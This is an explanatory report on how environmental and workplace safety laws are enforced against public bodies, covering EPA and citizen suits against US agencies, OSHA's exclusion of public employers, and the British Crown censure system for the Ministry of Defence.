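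*Whitman* is an inconvenience when EPA is dealing with a private utility, because EPA can still go to trial. EPA can't do that with most federal agencies, because the Justice Department rules it out. *Whitman* may carry less weight since *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), in which the Supreme Court treated a compliance order under the Clean Water Act as a final decision with legal consequences and let an Idaho couple challenge it. *Whitman* also concerned TVA, which had its own lawyers and a statutory right to sue, so it is poor evidence of how the Army would respond to an order that the president supported.

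### The case for letting EPA sue

Tucker, a senior lawyer in an EPA regional office writing in a personal capacity, argued in *The Manacled Octopus* (2005) that the Constitution probably does not forbid EPA from suing other federal agencies. He wrote that the Supreme Court looks past the names of the parties and asks whether the issue is one that courts traditionally decide and whether the two sides are truly opposed. A dispute over who pays to clean up a dump easily meets both tests. EPA wants the polluter to pay and the polluter wants to pay less, even when the polluter is the Air Force.

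He also found the executive inconsistent. In 1991 the Justice Department joined a school district in asking a court to halt a Nuclear Regulatory Commission order. A federal appeals court had also heard the department's challenge to a Federal Maritime Commission decision. But most of the court cases he cites involve an independent commission or a special prosecutor, and the department had already explained in 1985 why it thought such cases were different.

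Tucker's best counterexamples are two cases from the 1970s in which a federal appeals court accepted that it could hear the Agriculture Department's challenges to EPA's pesticide restrictions. The President could dismiss the heads of both agencies. But the Environmental Defense Fund, a private group, was a party to both cases, so EPA had an outside opponent in court regardless of how the judges viewed the Agriculture Department. No court seems to have decided a case in which EPA sues the Army with no other party involved, and the Justice Department can keep the question open by never filing such a suit.

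Tucker's practical argument is more persuasive. Federal agencies are often among the many polluters at privately owned Superfund sites. The Justice Department then represents both EPA, which is trying to recover the cleanup cost, and the agency resisting payment. One government lawyer may question a witness for both EPA's claim and the other agency's defence. EPA can order a federal polluter to help clean up a site only with the Justice Department's consent, and EPA rarely asks because the department is unlikely to agree. Settlements are more lenient towards federal agencies as a result. Private polluters accept fixed payment dates and penalties for lateness, whereas the standard terms for federal agencies require payment as soon as reasonably practicable, with Justice Department mediation if no payment has arrived after 120 days.

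He proposed a modest remedy in which the Justice Department would keep its veto but put a "firewall" between the lawyers for EPA and the lawyers for the polluting agency. That would make it harder for one side's lawyers to soften their case, but it would not help if the White House wanted to drop an order.

### States and citizens as outside enforcers

Despite these arguments, a state, a tribe or a private citizen can sue a federal agency, as EPA acknowledges. The Clean Air Act, as quoted by the MGKF Litigation Blog, allows "any person" to sue any violator, "including (i) the United States". Most other environmental statutes have a similar section. The plaintiff must first notify EPA, the state and the alleged violator, usually 60 days before suing, and cannot sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting its own case. Citizens have brought more than 2,000 such suits in about five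 decades, against private and public defendants, according to the Sabin Center's *The End of Citizen Suits for Environmental Protection?*.

The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue a federal agency, such as the Air Force, to enforce either an emission limit or an EPA order, but a suit to enforce the limit is stronger. The Office of Legal Counsel pointed out in 1997 that the President could tell EPA to withdraw or change its order while a citizen's case was pending. He cannot withdraw an emission limit that way, because changing a regulation requires a formal process that people can challenge in court.

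In June 2026 the Justice Department claimed a power that would let it end citizen suits altogether. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that April. It alleged that xAI was powering a data centre in Memphis with gas turbines across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, that lacked the permits and pollution controls the Clean Air Act requires. Mississippi's regulator had accepted that trailer-mounted turbines were temporary and needed no permit, and EPA had not brought a case. On 15 June the department asked to join the suit as a plaintiff and dismiss it. A conservative law firm had made a similar argument in a water case, but Wittenberg (2026), in *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*, reported that the federal government had never before endorsed it.

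The Justice Department's statutory argument started from the Clean Air Act, which gives EPA the right to intervene in a citizen suit. Once the government intervenes, the department said, it counts as an original plaintiff, and court rules let a plaintiff drop a case without the judge's permission before the defendant has answered. The underlying constitutional claim was that enforcing federal law, including deciding not to enforce it, belongs to the President. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by an environmental law firm, compares the claimed power to drop citizen suits with the government's power under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud on its behalf. Congress wrote that power into the False Claims Act but not into the Clean Air Act.

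The government also cited national security. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer declared that the military depended on Grok, the xAI chatbot that the turbines support.

Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October 2026 that the government could join the case but could not end it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would let the government end the case, IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reported. Congress had specified that the government can block a citizen suit by starting its own case and pursuing it diligently. She called the national-security argument irrelevant to the motion. The government had tried to appeal in September, before she ruled, but the appeals court refused to pause the case.

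Four days after the ruling, the government filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the suit could not continue over the government's objection (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and held that citizen suits do not violate the President's constitutional powers, because citizens sue "on their own behalf, in their own name" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). She had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. At the end of November the government was asking her to let it appeal (Setty 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

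The outcome so far is one trial judge's opinion, and the appeals court above her may be less sure. Several of its judges raised related concerns when dissenting in a 2024 citizen suit against ExxonMobil, and three Supreme Court justices raised related questions in a 2023 False Claims Act case.

The government's best argument is that penalties in a Clean Air Act citizen suit go to the Treasury, so a plaintiff who demands them looks rather like a private prosecutor. Brown answered that the penalties also redress harm to the plaintiffs, presumably by deterring further pollution. The government's argument is much weaker when neighbours ask only for an order to stop, and weakest when the defendant is an agency, since a penalty would then move public money back to the Treasury. If the government tried to end a suit against an agency by joining it, the United States would be on both sides, which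 the department has argued since 1985 that a court cannot allow. The government would therefore have to rely on its broader constitutional claim. If the Supreme Court accepted that claim, an administration could shield its own agencies, as well as private companies, from citizen suits.

### A worked example: an army base

Suppose an Army base has a permit to store drums of used solvent in a state authorized to run its own hazardous waste program. The base keeps the drums too long and some of them leak. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) applies, and since 1992 it has had one of the broadest waivers of sovereign immunity.

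| | Inspect | Order | Fine | Sue the Army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes, for past violations too | Yes |
| EPA | Yes, at least yearly | Yes | Yes, within the executive | No |
| Neighbours | No | No | No | Yes, after giving notice |

The state poses the main enforcement risk to the Army. Its inspectors can enter the base, order it to move the drums and fine it for violations in the months before the order. If the Army refuses to comply, the state can ask a judge for an injunction and then for daily fines until the base obeys. If the solvent had instead run through a pipe into a river, the state could still have sought a court order, but it could not have fined the Army for discharge that occurred before the order.

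EPA must inspect federal hazardous-waste sites every year, and it can issue its own orders and penalties. An agency such as the Army is entitled to confer with EPA's Administrator before an order becomes final. If the agency still objects, the dispute goes to higher officials in the executive branch.

A citizen suit over a hazardous-waste violation can start as soon as the plaintiff has given notice, and it is barred only when EPA or the state is already pursuing a case in court. EPA can take a company to court but not the Army, so only a case brought by the state can block neighbours from suing the Army.

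If a private contractor runs the storage yard, EPA can take enforcement action directly against the contractor, including in court. Individual soldiers and civilian employees do not owe civil penalties for what they do on duty, though prosecutors can charge them with crimes.

The President can also exempt the base from RCRA for renewable one-year periods if he finds that the country's "paramount interest" requires it. President Clinton did this in 1995 for the secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51, after former workers sued over the burning of hazardous waste there. The exemption excused the Air Force from disclosing classified information about the site. The courts then dismissed the workers' case against the Air Force because it could not proceed without state secrets.

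## Checking whether workplace safety law covers public employees

A state can fine the Army for leaking solvent drums, but not when the solvent burns a civilian employee. Injuries at work come under a different statute, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, and Congress has not consented to fines against federal agencies under it. Most of the Act does not apply at all to cities and states as employers.

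The Act places its duties on "employers", and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, inspects and fines them. Section 3(5), reproduced in OSHA's *Definitions*, excludes from that term the federal government, except for the Postal Service, and "any State or political subdivision of a State", including counties, cities and school districts. A nurse at a state hospital in Alabama therefore cannot ask OSHA for an inspection, though a nurse at a private hospital there can.

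This seems inconsistent with the Labor Department's account of the law. The department notes in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) that Congress rejected every amendment that would have left any employee unprotected. It cites two special provisions, section 19 for federal workers and section 18(c)(6) for state workers. But section 18(c)(6) applies only where a state chooses to run its own safety programme.

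| Employer | Who enforces | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | OSHA, or the state if it has a full plan | Yes |
| State or local body, state with a plan | The state | Varies by state |
| State or local body, state without a plan | Nobody under the Act | No |
| Federal agency | The agency itself, with OSHA inspections | No |
| Postal Service | OSHA | Yes |
| Contractor at an Energy Department site | Usually the Energy Department | Yes |

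### Federal agencies: notices without fines

Section 19 requires the head of each federal agency to run a safety programme consistent with OSHA's standards. President Carter's Executive Order 12196 (1980) also requires agencies to comply with those standards and admit OSHA's inspectors, but it exempts uniformed personnel and uniquely military equipment and operations.

An OSHA inspector who finds an unguarded saw in a naval workshop issues a notice that identifies the standard and sets a date for the repair, much as she would for a private employer, but she cannot fine the Navy. A private employer who disagrees with her can go to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal, while the Navy takes its objection to more senior OSHA officials. Under this form of self-regulation, OSHA can inspect from outside and identify violations, but a commander who ignores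 the notice risks little beyond pressure from his own superiors.

### State plans

A state can take over workplace safety regulation from OSHA if its programme is at least as effective as the federal one, and OSHA pays up to half the cost. A state that does this for private firms must cover its public employees too. A state can also adopt a plan for public employees alone and leave private firms to OSHA.

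OSHA's *State Plans* lists 22 full plans, in 21 states and Puerto Rico. Another seven plans cover only state and local government workers, in Connecticut, Illinois, Maine, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and the Virgin Islands. The other 23 states have no approved plan. States have been slow to volunteer. OSHA's 2004 list, *State Occupational Safety and Health Plans*, included four public-only plans, and only Illinois, Maine and Massachusetts have added one since.

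The usual figure for the workers left out, 8.1 million state and local employees in 24 states, comes from the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Protecting America's Workers Act Fact Sheet*. The fact sheet is undated and comes from supporters of a bill to cover these workers. Its count of 24 states suggests it predates the Massachusetts plan, so the number of workers left out may now be somewhat lower. Its description of them as having "no right to a safe workplace" is too strong, because some states, such as Ohio and Wisconsin, enforce safety rules for public employees under their own laws, without OSHA's approval or money.

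OSHA evaluates every approved state plan once a year, and anyone can complain to it about how a state runs one. It has less leverage over how states protect public employees than private ones. If a state neglects private workplaces, OSHA can withdraw its approval and send in its own inspectors. Doing the same over neglected public hospitals would leave their staff with no enforcer, since federal OSHA has no authority over them. OSHA can threaten to stop its share of the funding, but cutting it would leave the state with less money for inspections.

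### Injuries and deaths

Private employers recorded 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2025, the same rate as in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). That release has no separate rate for state and local government. The latest one is for 2024, when the national public-sector rate was 4.4 (Rheams and Donnellan, 2026, *Oregon Occupational Injury and Illness Survey Summary, Table, and Appendices*). The rate was 3.0 for state governments and 4.8 for local governments, whose rate was more than twice that of private employers.

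The national total for 2025 suggests that little has changed. Occupational Health & Safety's *Minnesota Reports Record-Low Estimated Workplace Injury and Illness Rate for 2025* (2026) puts it at 3.1 million cases, public and private together. Subtracting the 2.4 million private cases leaves roughly 700,000 for state and local government, compared with 660,000 in 2024, according to Barab's *Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses Decline in Last Biden Year* (2026). The national total is rounded too coarsely to show whether the state and local figure rose.

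Deaths on the job, by contrast, are less common among government workers than among workers overall. The latest annual report by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, put the government fatality rate at 2.0 per 100,000 workers, up from 1.8, according to a summary by the World Socialist Web Site (2026). The rate for all workers in 2024 was 3.3, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Government employs few farmhands or miners, whose jobs are far deadlier than work in an office or a school. The rate was 20.9 in agriculture, forestry and fishing and 13.8 in mining and oil extraction. Barab counted 367 deaths among state and local employees in 2024, up from 356.

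So public employees are hurt more often and killed less often than private ones, and the kind of work explains part of both differences. The best breakdown is by Maloney, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and uses data for 2011. Local firefighters had 13.5 cases per 100 full-time workers that year and local police had 11.3, against 3.5 in private industry. Among cases that made someone miss at least a day of work, violence by people or animals caused 23 per cent in state government and under 4 per cent in private industry.

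Removing police and firefighters from Maloney's figures lowers the local government rate only from 6.1 to between 5.7 and 5.8, though, because there are not many of them. Schools matter more. They accounted for nearly four in ten local government cases, at a rate of 5.0, and education workers in local government had more than twice the injury rate of those in private education.

Comparing public and private employers in the same industry helps only a little. In 2024 state nursing and residential care facilities had 8.3 injury and illness cases per 100 workers, against 5.5 for private ones, and state hospitals had 6.9 against 5.1. Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA who had earlier run the safety programme of a public employees' union, cites these rates as evidence that public work is more dangerous. But in 2011 about 38 per cent of state hospital employees worked in psychiatric and substance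 abuse hospitals, compared with 2 per cent of private hospital employees. Minnesota has a full state plan, which covers public employees, yet its state hospitals had 17.0 cases per 100 workers in 2025, the highest rate of any industry in the state. Legal coverage has not made those hospitals safe, though they might be more dangerous without it.

Another check is to compare public employees in states with and without a plan. Maloney published public-sector rates for 34 states. The eight that have no plan today averaged 4.7, and the other 26 averaged 5.3. New York, California, New Jersey, Connecticut and Maine had the five highest rates, and all five now have plans.

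Inspections are a less likely cause of the difference in injury rates than employers writing down more injuries where an inspector may check the log, and the states also differ in the work their employees do. The figures come from employers, and Barab cites evidence that the true number of injuries is two to three times higher. Maloney had no rate to publish for the other 15 states without a plan, in some cases because the state did not take part in the survey. The places where nobody enforces safety rules for public employees mostly also have the poorest records of those employees' injuries. A regulator who took the low recorded rates as a sign of safety would make the same mistake as one who trusted a water system that never sent in its samples.

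### The Postal Service

In September 1998 the Postal Employees' Safety Enhancement Act made the Postal Service an "employer" by adding a few words in brackets to section 3(5). J. J. Keller's *Definitions* notes that it also amended section 19, on federal agency programmes. OSHA could already inspect sorting centres, and the change also let it fine the Postal Service as it would a private courier.

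The lawmakers expected the Postal Service to pass the cost on to the public. The 1998 law barred it from cutting services because it had paid a safety penalty, and from considering the cost of safety compliance when deciding whether to close a post office. Most laws that allow fines on public bodies have no safeguards like these.

The change let OSHA seek orders against the Postal Service as well as fine it. In 2009 and 2010, OSHA inspectors found the same electrical hazards at one mail processing centre after another, and proposed fines of hundreds of thousands of dollars at single sites. OSHA then asked the Review Commission for an order covering all of the roughly 350 processing centres. In a 2013 settlement, the Postal Service agreed to change its electrical work practices nationwide. With any other federal agency, OSHA would have had to send notices site by site and rely on headquarters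 to notice the pattern.

The Postal Service can also defend itself as a private company would. In 2020 an administrative law judge threw out five citations over letter carriers who had fallen ill in the heat, because OSHA had not proved its case. Employers that can contest fines will sometimes win, but the hearing also puts the evidence before a judge who works for neither side.

It is much harder to tell whether postal workers suffered fewer injuries as a result. OSHA changed its rules for recording injuries in January 2002, about three years after the law, so figures from before and after that change are not comparable. Sorting machines also changed the work in those years. The possibility of a fine gives managers a new reason to leave an injury off the log, which would make the law look more effective than it was. A convincing evaluation would need a measure that postal managers don't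 control, such as hospital admissions or accepted compensation claims.

It is also uncertain how far the Postal Service example extends to other federal bodies. The Postal Service earns its money from postage and has its own board of governors, whom the President can remove only for cause. The Justice Department's objection to lawsuits between agencies therefore applies much less strongly to a dispute between OSHA and the Postal Service than to one between OSHA and the Navy.

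### Contractors at Energy Department sites

Private contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories and weapons plants, and their staff are not federal employees. OSHA would normally cover them, but under section 4(b)(1) of the 1970 Act it does not apply to working conditions that another federal agency has authority to regulate and does regulate. The Energy Department regulates these workers' conditions under 10 CFR 851, issued in 2006.

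The regulation followed a 2002 statute that required the department to write enforceable safety rules for its contractors. Before that, the department relied mainly on contract terms. A contractor must now submit a written safety programme, get the department's approval and follow it, along with many of OSHA's own standards. If it breaks the rules, the department's enforcement office can investigate and propose a civil penalty, originally up to $70,000 per violation, with a separate penalty possible for each day the violation continues. The department can instead reduce the contractor's fee, but it may not do both for the same violation.

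Contractors therefore face fines, while the department and its employees do not. If an electrical panel explodes in front of a contractor's electrician and a federal inspector, only the electrician's employer can be fined, because the two workers come under different safety rules.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the department is both the contractor's customer and its safety enforcer. The department sets the production schedule, decides what to spend on old buildings and judges whether the contractor broke the rules. If the department declined to pay for a repair, its enforcement office has to decide whether to penalise the contractor for a choice the office's own colleagues made. By the definitions used for the other cases, this is self-regulation, even though a private company pays the fine.

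### Attempts to close the gap

Democrats in Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to remove the exclusion, but none has become law. The current Senate bill would redefine "employer" to include the United States, the states and their subdivisions, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*. A House bill with the same aim would take effect 90 days after enactment, or after 36 months in some cases, according to Congress Docket's *To amend the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*. Both bills would leave state plans in place. Massachusetts, the latest state to act, put its public employees under OSHA-level standards by state law and then received approval for its plan in 2022.

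The federalism objection is that the federal government should not tell a state how to run its own workforce. This is a weak constitutional argument. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), the Supreme Court let Congress apply federal wage law to a city's transit agency, and safety law would work in much the same way. Congress may not order states to run an inspection programme, but OSHA's own inspectors could do the work under these bills, and states are not immune from suits by the federal government. The objection has still been strong enough politically to keep the exclusion in place for more than fifty years.

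Cost is the stronger objection, since cities would have to pay for machine guards, trench supports and training out of local taxes, without matching federal money. But 27 states already require this of their own public bodies, and private employers everywhere do it without a subsidy. OSHA's capacity is a more serious problem. According to the AFL-CIO report, there are about five inspectors for every million workers, a historic low, and the bills would make them responsible for millions more workers. Without more inspectors, a school district in Alabama would have a new legal duty but might never be inspected.

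## Enforcing safety law against the British Crown

British workplace safety law covers many public bodies that the American Act leaves out. Councils, schools and hospitals owe their staff the same duties as private employers, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, can prosecute them. The HSE can censure but not prosecute Crown bodies, which are government departments, their executive agencies and some of the bodies that departments sponsor. The Ministry of Defence is therefore in much the same position as the US Navy under OSHA.

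### What section 48 covers

Section 48 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies the main part of the Act to the Crown, "except sections 21 to 25 and 33 to 42". Sections 21 to 25 cover the notices inspectors use to make an employer fix a hazard or stop work, and sections 33 to 42 cover offences and penalties. The Crown must still protect its employees as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors can still enter its premises and demand evidence. A minister may also exempt the Crown from any of these duties for the safety of the state.

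The immunity does not extend to people who work for the Crown, whom a court can fine or, for some offences, imprison. HSE promised in 1975 to prosecute a Crown servant only where it would prosecute a private employee, for example over reckless disregard of safety, and never as a substitute for prosecuting the department. The Cabinet Office has called such prosecutions "highly unlikely".

### From accident to censure

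HSE investigates Crown bodies using the same criteria as for private firms, according to *Procedures for enforcing health and safety requirements in Crown bodies*, a note that the Cabinet Office sent to departments in 2001. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Military exercises and the duty of care* (2020) reports that Philip White, then HSE's director of regulation, told MPs that HSE treats a death in military training like a death on a building site.

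If inspectors find a hazard, they can issue a Crown improvement notice, which sets a deadline for fixing it, or a Crown prohibition notice, which tells the Crown body to stop the work. These notices have no legal force. A private employer can appeal against a notice to an employment tribunal, while a Crown body appeals to the inspector's manager and then to the head of HSE.

HSE can issue a Crown notice much sooner than a censure. After Marine Benjamin McQueen died while diving in Portland Harbour in November 2018, HSE served two improvement notices on the Ministry of Defence within about three months, according to Kingsley Napley's *Crown Censure for the MoD after health and safety failings* (2020). The censure followed in September 2020.

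HSE can begin a censure if the evidence would give a realistic prospect of conviction in court. Ignoring a Crown notice can meet that test. In 2007 HSE censured the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, for failing to comply with a notice about cold, draughty offices in Bathgate.

The censure takes place at a meeting chaired by a senior HSE inspector. HSE sends its case to the Crown body in advance. At the meeting, the investigating inspector explains why the facts would justify prosecution, and a senior manager from the body replies. Nobody calls witnesses. Trade union safety representatives may observe, but other outsiders need the body's permission. HSE aims to get the body to acknowledge the failure and promise improvements.

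If the managers dispute the evidence, they can ask a more senior HSE official to review it. If HSE still believes that it could have prosecuted, its head writes to the department's top civil servant for agreement to record the censure. The procedure doesn't cover what happens if the civil servant refuses. This may seldom matter. White told MPs that the ministry rarely argued and that prosecutions involve more lawyers.

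HSE then tells the department's headquarters, which informs the minister. HSE also adds the case to a public register and usually issues a press notice, but the body pays nothing.

HSE has censured itself over an accident in October 2016, when a hydrogen vessel burst at its laboratory and burned a worker. HSE accepted the censure and admitted breaching its duty, according to HSM's *HSE issued with Crown Censure over worker injury*.

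### Who has received censures

HSE's register lists 46 censures between May 1999 and October 2024, or fewer than two a year.

| Period | Defence bodies | Prison services | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| 2005–2009 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2010–2014 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2015–2019 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 2020–2024 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | **29** | **7** | **10** | **46** |

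The defence column includes 26 censures of the ministry and its armed services, two of defence laboratories and one of a reserve forces association. Recipients outside defence include the Royal Mint, the Highways Agency and the Border Agency. Few investigations end in censure. HSE carried out 190 investigations into defence activities between January 2000 and July 2015, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Beyond endurance?* (2016), and HSE's register shows 15 censures of the ministry and its services in that period.

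Censures can also be slow. In August 2002 an explosives test killed Terry Jupp, who worked for Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory. Prosecutors charged two managers with manslaughter, but the cases collapsed before trial, in 2005 and 2007, according to HSE. HSE censured Dstl in February 2011, eight and a half years after the explosion.

### The Brecon Beacons march

On 13 July 2013, one of the hottest days of the year, 78 soldiers set out on a special forces selection march in the mountains of south Wales. Stevens writes in *Crown censure is not enough to prevent MoD failings* that they had to cover about 30 km, with five checkpoints, in eight hours and 48 minutes. Each carried a rucksack of about 49 lb, a dummy rifle, food and water.

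Three reservists, Craig Roberts, Edward Maher and James Dunsby, died from overheating. Dunsby died in hospital more than two weeks after the march. Ten others suffered heat illness. In July 2015 the coroner, Louise Hunt, found that neglect had contributed to the deaths. According to Morning Star's *MoD blamed for deaths of SAS trio in training exercise*, she said all three men would have survived if the organisers had followed the ministry's own rules on heat. The inquest heard that the organisers either did not know the rules or did not follow them. The Independent's *Ministry of Defence escapes prosecution over deaths on SAS march* also reported evidence of too little supervision, water and medical support.

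HSE found that the ministry had failed to plan for, assess and manage the risk of heat illness, and censured it on 31 March 2016. The ministry accepted the censure and apologised (BBC News' *MoD censured over Brecon Beacons SAS march deaths*).

The military's chief prosecutor, Andrew Cayley, at first decided not to charge two men over their part in the march. After the families asked for a review, he took outside legal advice and charged both with neglect of duty. The judge dismissed the case after the prosecution had presented its evidence, because the failures were systemic and the two men were not responsible for them. HSE could not prosecute the ministry, which was responsible for the system, so nobody was convicted over the three deaths.

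### Two fatal accidents at Castlemartin

In May 2012, a bullet killed Ranger Michael Maguire of the Royal Irish Regiment during a live-fire exercise at the Castlemartin ranges in Pembrokeshire. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that the Ministry of Defence had no safe system of work and had also endangered people on a nearby beach. HSE censured the ministry in March 2015.

Civilian prosecutors considered the case twice and brought no charges, but Cayley later won three convictions. One officer was convicted of gross negligence manslaughter and went to prison, for 18 months as Cayley recalled. A lieutenant colonel and a warrant officer were convicted of neglect of duty, and both were fined and lost seniority. Individual blame was easier to establish here than in the Brecon Beacons case, but the ministry itself still received only the censure.

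In June 2017 a gun exploded on a Challenger 2 tank at the same ranges, killing Corporals Darren Neilson and Matthew Hatfield. The contractor, Rheinmetall BAE Systems Land, had produced the safety case, a document setting out the argument and evidence that the tank and gun were safe enough to use. The ministry was responsible for ensuring that the safety case was adequate. By July 2026, HSE had authorised a criminal charge against the company and a censure of the ministry.

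Neither decision is a finding of guilt, and the censure meeting had not yet taken place when HSE announced them. But the company faces a criminal trial and, if convicted, an unlimited fine, while the ministry faces only the meeting and an entry on a register.

### What the ministry changed, and what happened next

In April 2015, before the Brecon Beacons censure, the ministry set up the Defence Safety Authority, an internal regulator that also took over military air safety. The Authority investigated the march, made 114 recommendations and warned that reservists were still not preparing enough for selection, according to SHP's *Brecon Beacon soldier deaths*. In 2019 the ministry accepted a review that led to a central safety directorate and a safety committee. The ministry's top civil servant chairs the committee, which meets quarterly and includes the most senior commanders.

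HSE also spent three years inspecting live firing and physically arduous training, and took no formal action during that time. Its director of field operations, Samantha Peace, told MPs in 2020 that the managers it visited understood the risks and that the ministry had acted on earlier censures. But she warned that such changes can be lost when an organisation forgets why it made them. The inspections also covered only centrally run training.

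Similar deaths have followed censures. In July 2016, less than four months after the censure, Corporal Joshua Hoole collapsed and died on an Army fitness test near Brecon on another hot day. The same coroner later criticised the Army for failing to apply its heat rules. A month after Hoole's death, and less than 18 months after the Maguire censure, a bullet killed Private Conor McPherson during a night exercise at Otterburn. HSE found that the Army had planned the exercise poorly and had not followed its own code of practice. HSE had also censured the ministry over diver training in 2004, and two more servicemen died in diver training in 2018.

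These cases show that a censure does not reliably stop a failure from recurring, but they can't show whether training would have been more dangerous without censures. The Defence Committee counted 135 deaths in training and exercises between January 2000 and February 2016, about eight a year. In July 2020, one of its members put the number since 2010 at 52, about five a year. The two periods overlap, the counts may use different definitions, and the armed forces also became smaller.

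### The National Health Service

British hospitals once had the same Crown immunity. In August 1984 salmonella spread through Stanley Royd, a psychiatric hospital in Wakefield, and 19 patients died. Inspectors could not prosecute a health authority over an unhygienic kitchen. In 1986, after a public inquiry, Parliament made health authorities subject to food and workplace safety law. Another Act in 1990 removed most of their remaining immunity.

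HSE has since prosecuted NHS trusts. In 2014 a judge fined the Mid Staffordshire trust £200,000 after hospital staff failed to give insulin to a diabetic patient, Gillian Astbury, who died. In July 2013, nine days before the Brecon Beacons march, 18-year-old Connor Sparrowhawk, who had epilepsy, drowned in a bath at a unit run by the Southern Health trust. In 2018 a judge fined the trust £2 million over his death and that of another patient. Both the march and the drowning led to findings of serious failure under the same Act, but only the trust was prosecuted.

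The health service's experience shows that a large public body can keep operating when regulators can prosecute it. That experience is much weaker evidence that prosecution makes patients safer, because hospitals changed in many other ways after 1986 and no comparable group kept its immunity.

### Corporate manslaughter

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removes Crown immunity for corporate manslaughter, which is called corporate homicide in Scotland. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management's failings are a substantial part of that breach. The Act covers government departments, including the Ministry of Defence. A court can impose an unlimited fine, order the organisation to fix the problem and make it publicise its conviction. In England and Wales, a prosecution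 needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

The exemptions cover much of what departments do. The Act does not apply to deaths that result from public policy decisions, including decisions about how to allocate public money. It also excludes deaths that result from functions only the state can perform, unless the body employed the victim, occupied the premises or held the victim in custody. Further exemptions cover parts of policing, emergency response and child protection.

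The Act exempts the armed forces' combat operations and preparation for them, hazardous training that the forces consider necessary to stay effective, and anything done by members of the special forces. Cayley told MPs that he did not instinctively regard the Brecon Beacons march as hazardous training, a term he associated with live ammunition. The hazardous training exemption might therefore not have prevented a prosecution, but the special forces exemption could still have protected the ministry.

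No jury appears to have convicted a Crown body under the Act. Convictions are difficult even without Crown immunity. In 2025 a jury acquitted the North East London mental health trust of corporate manslaughter over the death of a patient, Alice Figueiredo, but convicted it of a lesser safety offence. Prosecutors could not have brought that lesser charge against a Crown body.

### Should the immunity go?

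The Defence Committee argued in 2016 that soldiers' lives are worth no less than civilians' and that it should be possible to prosecute the ministry wherever HSE has issued a censure. The government rejected the committee's proposals to change the military exemptions in the 2007 Act, and a defence minister cited that rejection when asked about them in February 2020 (Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2020)). Stevens goes further than the committee, arguing that the ministry has no reason to learn its lessons while it keeps its immunity.

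The main argument for keeping the Crown's immunity under section 48 is that soldiers need realistic training, and fear of prosecution might make commanders too cautious. Cayley supported the exemption for hazardous training for this reason. This is a better argument for the exemptions in the 2007 Act than for section 48. The 1974 Act requires only what is reasonably practicable, HSE already takes the need for realism into account, and ministers can exempt particular activities. The argument also doesn't apply to civilian hazards such as asbestos in prisons or cold tax offices.

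White's objections were more practical. He favoured a serious review but warned that it would be hard to lift immunity for hazardous training alone, and that HSE did not yet understand all the consequences. He also said that immunity had not stopped HSE from investigating or publicising failures. That is true, but the process has not been fast, even without a trial.

Abolition would also leave a gap overseas, since 55 of the 135 deaths the committee counted happened outside HSE's jurisdiction. The committee wanted HSE to investigate such deaths, but White told MPs in 2020 that local authorities should do it.

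The pattern continued in November 2026, when HSE censured the ministry over the death of Private Jethro Watson-Pickering, whose armoured vehicle hit a tree on Salisbury Plain in October 2021. The collision swung the turret round, and a storage bin attached to it struck his head. HSE found that earlier incidents had not prompted a proper review of the risk assessments. The head of the Army accepted the censure and apologised, according to Forces News' *Head of the British Army apologises for soldier's death during exercise*. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, introduced in 2025, concerns the honesty of officials and public bodies and does not address section 48.

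Parliament could also let courts rule against Crown bodies without fining them. Under the Working Time Regulations, which limit working hours, HSE can ask the High Court to declare that a Crown body has broken the law. British environmental law has a similar provision. If Parliament extended this to workplace safety, a judge could test the evidence in public and rule against a department that disputed it, without a fine coming out of the defence budget.

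## Choosing penalties that change how an agency behaves

The law does not let British regulators fine Crown bodies. Where the law allows a fine, as it does against a New Jersey village or an Army base with leaking drums, the regulator still has to judge whether it would change what the body does. The usual theory of deterrence is that an operator obeys when obeying costs less than the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Konisky and Teodoro adapted this theory to public agencies by taking politics into account.

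### What each side weighs

In their model, a public and a private operator pay the same for equipment, but the public manager also has to win political support for the money. A violation hurts the private operator more, because regulators are more likely to penalise it and it can lose customers or investors. An agency is also more likely than a private firm to win an appeal to judges or legislators. These assumptions lead to their first hypothesis, that public agencies commit more violations than private firms.

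In Konisky and Teodoro's theory, a regulator weighs the harm of tolerating a violation against the drawbacks of penalising it. They assume that a given violation does the same harm whoever commits it, but that penalising a public agency has greater drawbacks than penalising a private firm, because the regulator may depend on the agency for services, sympathise with its managers or lose if it appeals. Their second hypothesis is therefore that regulators are less likely to impose severe penalties on public agencies.

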